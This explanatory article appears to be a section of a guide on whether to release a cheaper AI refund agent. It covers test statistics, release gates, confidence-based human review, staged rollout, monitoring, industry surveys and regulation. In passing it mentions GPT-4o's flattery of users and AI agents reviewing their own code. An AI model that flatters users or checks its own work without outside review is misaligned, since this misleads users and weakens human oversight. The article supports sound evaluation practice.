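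More testing is most valuable when the decision is close. If a failure cost $80 instead of $40, a half-point fall in the pass rate would exactly cancel the saving. A perfect test would then be worth about $2,700 a month, and it might make sense to pay for several thousand more tasks.

The limited release mainly protects customers against problems the test tasks missed. If the new version has a much worse fault than the tasks showed, nine in ten customers would avoid it. A month at 10% gives the shop only 2,000 conversations with the new version, too few to tell a fall of 0.5 points from one of 1.3. If the measured fall is accurate, the limited release costs the shop $3,600 a month in missed gains.

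### Why severe failures need their own gate

This calculation is valid only if the new version's failures cost about $40 on average. If the new agent got stuck in the repeated-refund loop, which costs $20,000, just one additional time in every 50,000 conversations, that would cancel the whole saving. The test of 2,000 tasks has only a 4% chance of revealing a fault that rare.

Even a severe failure that shows up in testing has little effect on the pass rate. If the system pays a thief in one of the 40 newly failing tasks, that failure lowers the score by 0.05 points, the same as a missing confirmation message would. One task that failed in the old version and passes in the new one would offset the drop.

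The shop therefore has a second release gate, a rule that can block a version whatever its overall score. If the new agent overpays in any of the 60 trials of the Dana test, the shop won't release it, even if it passes 99% of the other tasks. This gate can catch a common fault that has returned, but it can't rule out a rare one, so the shop still needs the refund limit in its payment tool.

A company should keep such gates for failures it can't accept. Ten gates that each blocked 2% of sound versions by chance would together block 18% of them. Some gates can rely on judgment instead of counts, like the one OpenAI gave its expert testers after the GPT-4o update.

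### How much work people have to check

The shop could also release the agent and have people check part of its work. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of the work people must check to reach a required success rate. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers.

In their case study, 16 AI systems audited hospital records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Under the rule that Chatrath and colleagues examined, the hospital accepts verdicts at or above a chosen level of confidence and sends the rest to a clinician. If *c* is the share accepted, *a* is the success rate among those and *h* is the reviewers' success rate, the combined success rate is:

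*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Chatrath and colleagues randomly split 750 cases into two halves. On the first half, they chose the confidence threshold that sent the fewest cases to review while reaching the target plus a five-point margin. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the second half. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval, not just the estimate, reached the target. Thresholds tend to look better on the cases used to choose them, and across all the targets they tried, only 46% qualified without the margin, while 95% qualified with it.

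The table gives results for a target of 76%. The first column of figures comes from the first half of the cases, and the other columns come from the second half.

| System | Success rate alone | Cases sent to review | Combined success rate | Lower end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
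| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human review because its stated confidence is worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong verdict were picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 60% of the time, counting ties as half. If confidence didn't help identify wrong verdicts, people would have to check almost half of either system's cases to reach 81% accuracy, the target plus the margin.

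GLM-5.2 was among the most accurate systems on its own, but it failed to qualify because its estimate was barely above the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five confidence levels, and none worked as a threshold, so it qualified only by sending every case to a person.

These review shares are rough because a system's share can change only in jumps, from one stated confidence level to the next. Some systems therefore end up with more review than the target requires. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed 61.9% review and MiniMax-M3 needed 33.9%, even though they were equally accurate and Qwen-3.7-Plus had more informative confidence.

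A larger weakness is that no clinician reviewed any cases in the experiment. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which also means that no system could exceed 90%. To reach a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to review. They report that at the 76% target, Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 67.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need them to be right 80.5% of the time. Reviewers also tend to receive the harder cases, so a company should measure their accuracy on those.

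The refund shop can use the same formula. Suppose its reviewers are right 99% of the time and it wants to raise the new agent's success rate from 97% to 98%. If it chose conversations at random, people would have to check half of them. If the tenth in which the agent is least confident contains half of its failures, checking only that tenth gives:

0.90 × 98.3% + 0.10 × 99% = 98.4%

At $2 per check, this costs $4,000 a month and prevents 280 failures that would have cost $11,200.

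Review also makes the release decision easier. If half of any additional failures are in the checked tenth, only about half reach customers, and the shop can tolerate a drop of two points instead of one. The whole interval from −1.3 to +0.3 is then acceptable. The shop should first check how many of the new version's 60 failures would have gone to review, because few would if the model is confident when it is wrong.

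### What evidence from live use adds

A staged release gives the new version to a small share of customers and increases that share in steps. It tests the agent with real customers and the real payment tool, which no simulation copies perfectly. At 10% of the shop's traffic, the new version handles about 67 conversations a day. If the shop grades those conversations, it would probably detect a five-point drop in the pass rate within a week. A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations would take about 150 days on average to appear.

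The steps also have to be long enough for problems to surface. The shop took nine days to discover the payment that Dana never approved. If a release starts with 10% of customers and the share doubles every three days, the shop would discover a similar payment from the first day just as the release reached 80%.

Live monitoring continues after the release and can act quickly, for example by pausing refunds when the day's total is three times the usual amount. It detects only what someone has chosen to measure, so response times and error counts can look normal while an agent pays the wrong person. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages but 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output. A shop can measure quality by running its test grader on live conversations,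 but the grader will miss the same kinds of errors that it misses in the test.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, as users' complaints about GPT-4o's flattery did. But customers seldom report overpayments, and complaints about a real fault can be hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, as they were with Claude Code.

A person who approves each payment can stop a mistake before it does harm, which incident reports can't. But reviewers have limited time and don't always understand what they are approving. Software companies already have this problem with AI-written code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as changes written by people, and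 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. At 47% of the respondents' organisations, AI agents reviewed their own code.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if people believe human review is overloaded. A refund is also much easier to check than a large change to a program. The shop can measure its own reviewers by mixing deliberately wrong refunds into their work, blocking their payment, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

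### How companies use automated results

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed companies several times in 2026 about how far they trust automated tests. The August survey had 140 respondents. Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% already allowed "certain production changes based on automated evaluation results alone" or were preparing to within a year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The July figure was 75%.

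The 56% is made up of 32% who already allowed such changes when the particular agent or change was low-risk, and 24% who were building towards it. The question covers changes to live systems in general, so a company might answer yes because an agent can correct a web page. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

Part of the shift could come from who answered, because each survey had a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat's readers and panel members. More of the August respondents made the final decisions on buying AI, but the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports that 24% of respondents in the October survey let agents make changes without human review. That is close to the 27% of all August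 respondents who already did so for some low-risk agents, which suggests that companies' plans changed more than their practice.

VentureBeat also asked about escaped failures, meaning failures in use that testing before release missed. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release reported at least one that had affected customers in the past 12 months. In October, 42% said that failures had got past their tests, and about half of those failures reached customers. The two figures don't show a trend, because the August figure counts only failures that affected customers. Kota gives 42% to 52% as the usual range in these surveys, which doesn't fit the August result. VentureBeat's earlier report, *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), found that half of 157 enterprises had released an agent that passed internal tests and then failed a customer, and that only one in twenty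 fully trusted automated evaluation.

These percentages don't measure how often tests miss a fault, because a company that releases 50 versions a year has many more chances to report a failure than one that releases two. If every release had only a 2% chance of an escaped failure, 64% of companies with 50 releases a year would report at least one.

### What official rules require

No general rule determines whether 97.0% is good enough for the shop. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and tools, but it avoids prescribing how much evaluation is sufficient, as El Filali and Bedar point out.

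NIST added more detailed documents in 2026, mostly about how to measure. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by March 31 on AI 800-2, a draft about running automated benchmarks on language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with findings on the reliability of agents. In AI 800-3, NIST offers statistical models that often measure the uncertainty in a score more precisely, and demonstrates them with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The shop could use these methods to narrow its interval, but it would still have to decide how large a loss to tolerate.

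A third document comes closer to the shop's problem. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft, AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build tests around their own objectives. NIST (2026) invited comments from people who use evaluation reports, including business decision-makers. By contrast, a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that work on AI testing, explicitly excludes the interpretation of results.

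The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its strictest duties for AI systems concern "high-risk" uses. Before release, providers must test these systems against predefined metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose. The Act leaves the choice of thresholds to the providers. After release, they must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and report serious incidents to the authorities.

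These duties are not yet in force. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment of July 2026 postponed them for many systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk category, but the shop could still fix its thresholds in advance.

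The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure that resembles a release gate for future versions. A company applying for authorisation of a medical device with AI can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what results each must achieve and what risks each might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as they meet the agreed criteria. The FDA thus judges whether the tolerated loss is acceptable before anyone has a result to defend. The procedure works less well for unforeseen changes, which may need a new application.

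Six large AI companies made looser promises in September 2026, when they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to. By December 31, each is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold an independent board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A shop that rents a model from one of these companies may eventually learn more about how its supplier tests,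 but it will still have to set its own threshold for refunds.

### What a usable report contains

A pass-rate report can support a decision only if the decision-maker can see what the shop tested, how it judged the results and what it agreed to accept. Kota recommends a record for each privacy test that includes the trigger, the expected behaviour, an objective way to judge success, the severity, the relevant versions, the person responsible for repairs and the changes that require a new test. Most of these items suit other tests too. The report for the new refund agent might contain the following.

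| Item | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to replace the current agent with the cheaper version |
| Limits set in advance | Loss of at most one point overall; no overpayment in the known-failure trials |
| System tested | Exact model version, instructions, tools, settings, provider route and step limits |
| Source of tasks | 2,000 random conversations from last month, except those with photographs |
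| Trials | One per task for each version, with no retries |
| Grader | Code that checks the database; people rechecked 200 trials and changed one verdict |
| Overall result | 1,950 passes before and 1,940 after; 40 newly failing, 30 newly passing; change of −1.3 to +0.3 points |
| Slices | Refunds to a new account passed 12 of 20 before and 11 of 20 after, too few to compare |
| Severe failures | No overpayment in 60 trials, which allows a rate of up to 5% in those situations |
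| Cost | $40 for an average failure; saving of $0.40 per conversation |
| Not tested | Photographs, conversations that resume after a long break, store credit |
| Decision and owner | The risk manager approves release to 10% of customers for two weeks, with people checking the least confident tenth |
| When to test again | Any change to the system, the grader or the mix of requests |

The report should keep the measurements separate from the assumptions about cost and human review, because they go out of date for different reasons. Chatrath and colleagues set out what to redo after each kind of change. If a failure turns out to cost $80 instead of $40, the shop can recalculate its decision from the existing results. If it changes the grader, it can regrade the saved transcripts and databases, provided they contain everything the new grader needs. If it changes the agent or starts selling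 to a different kind of customer, it has to run the tests again.
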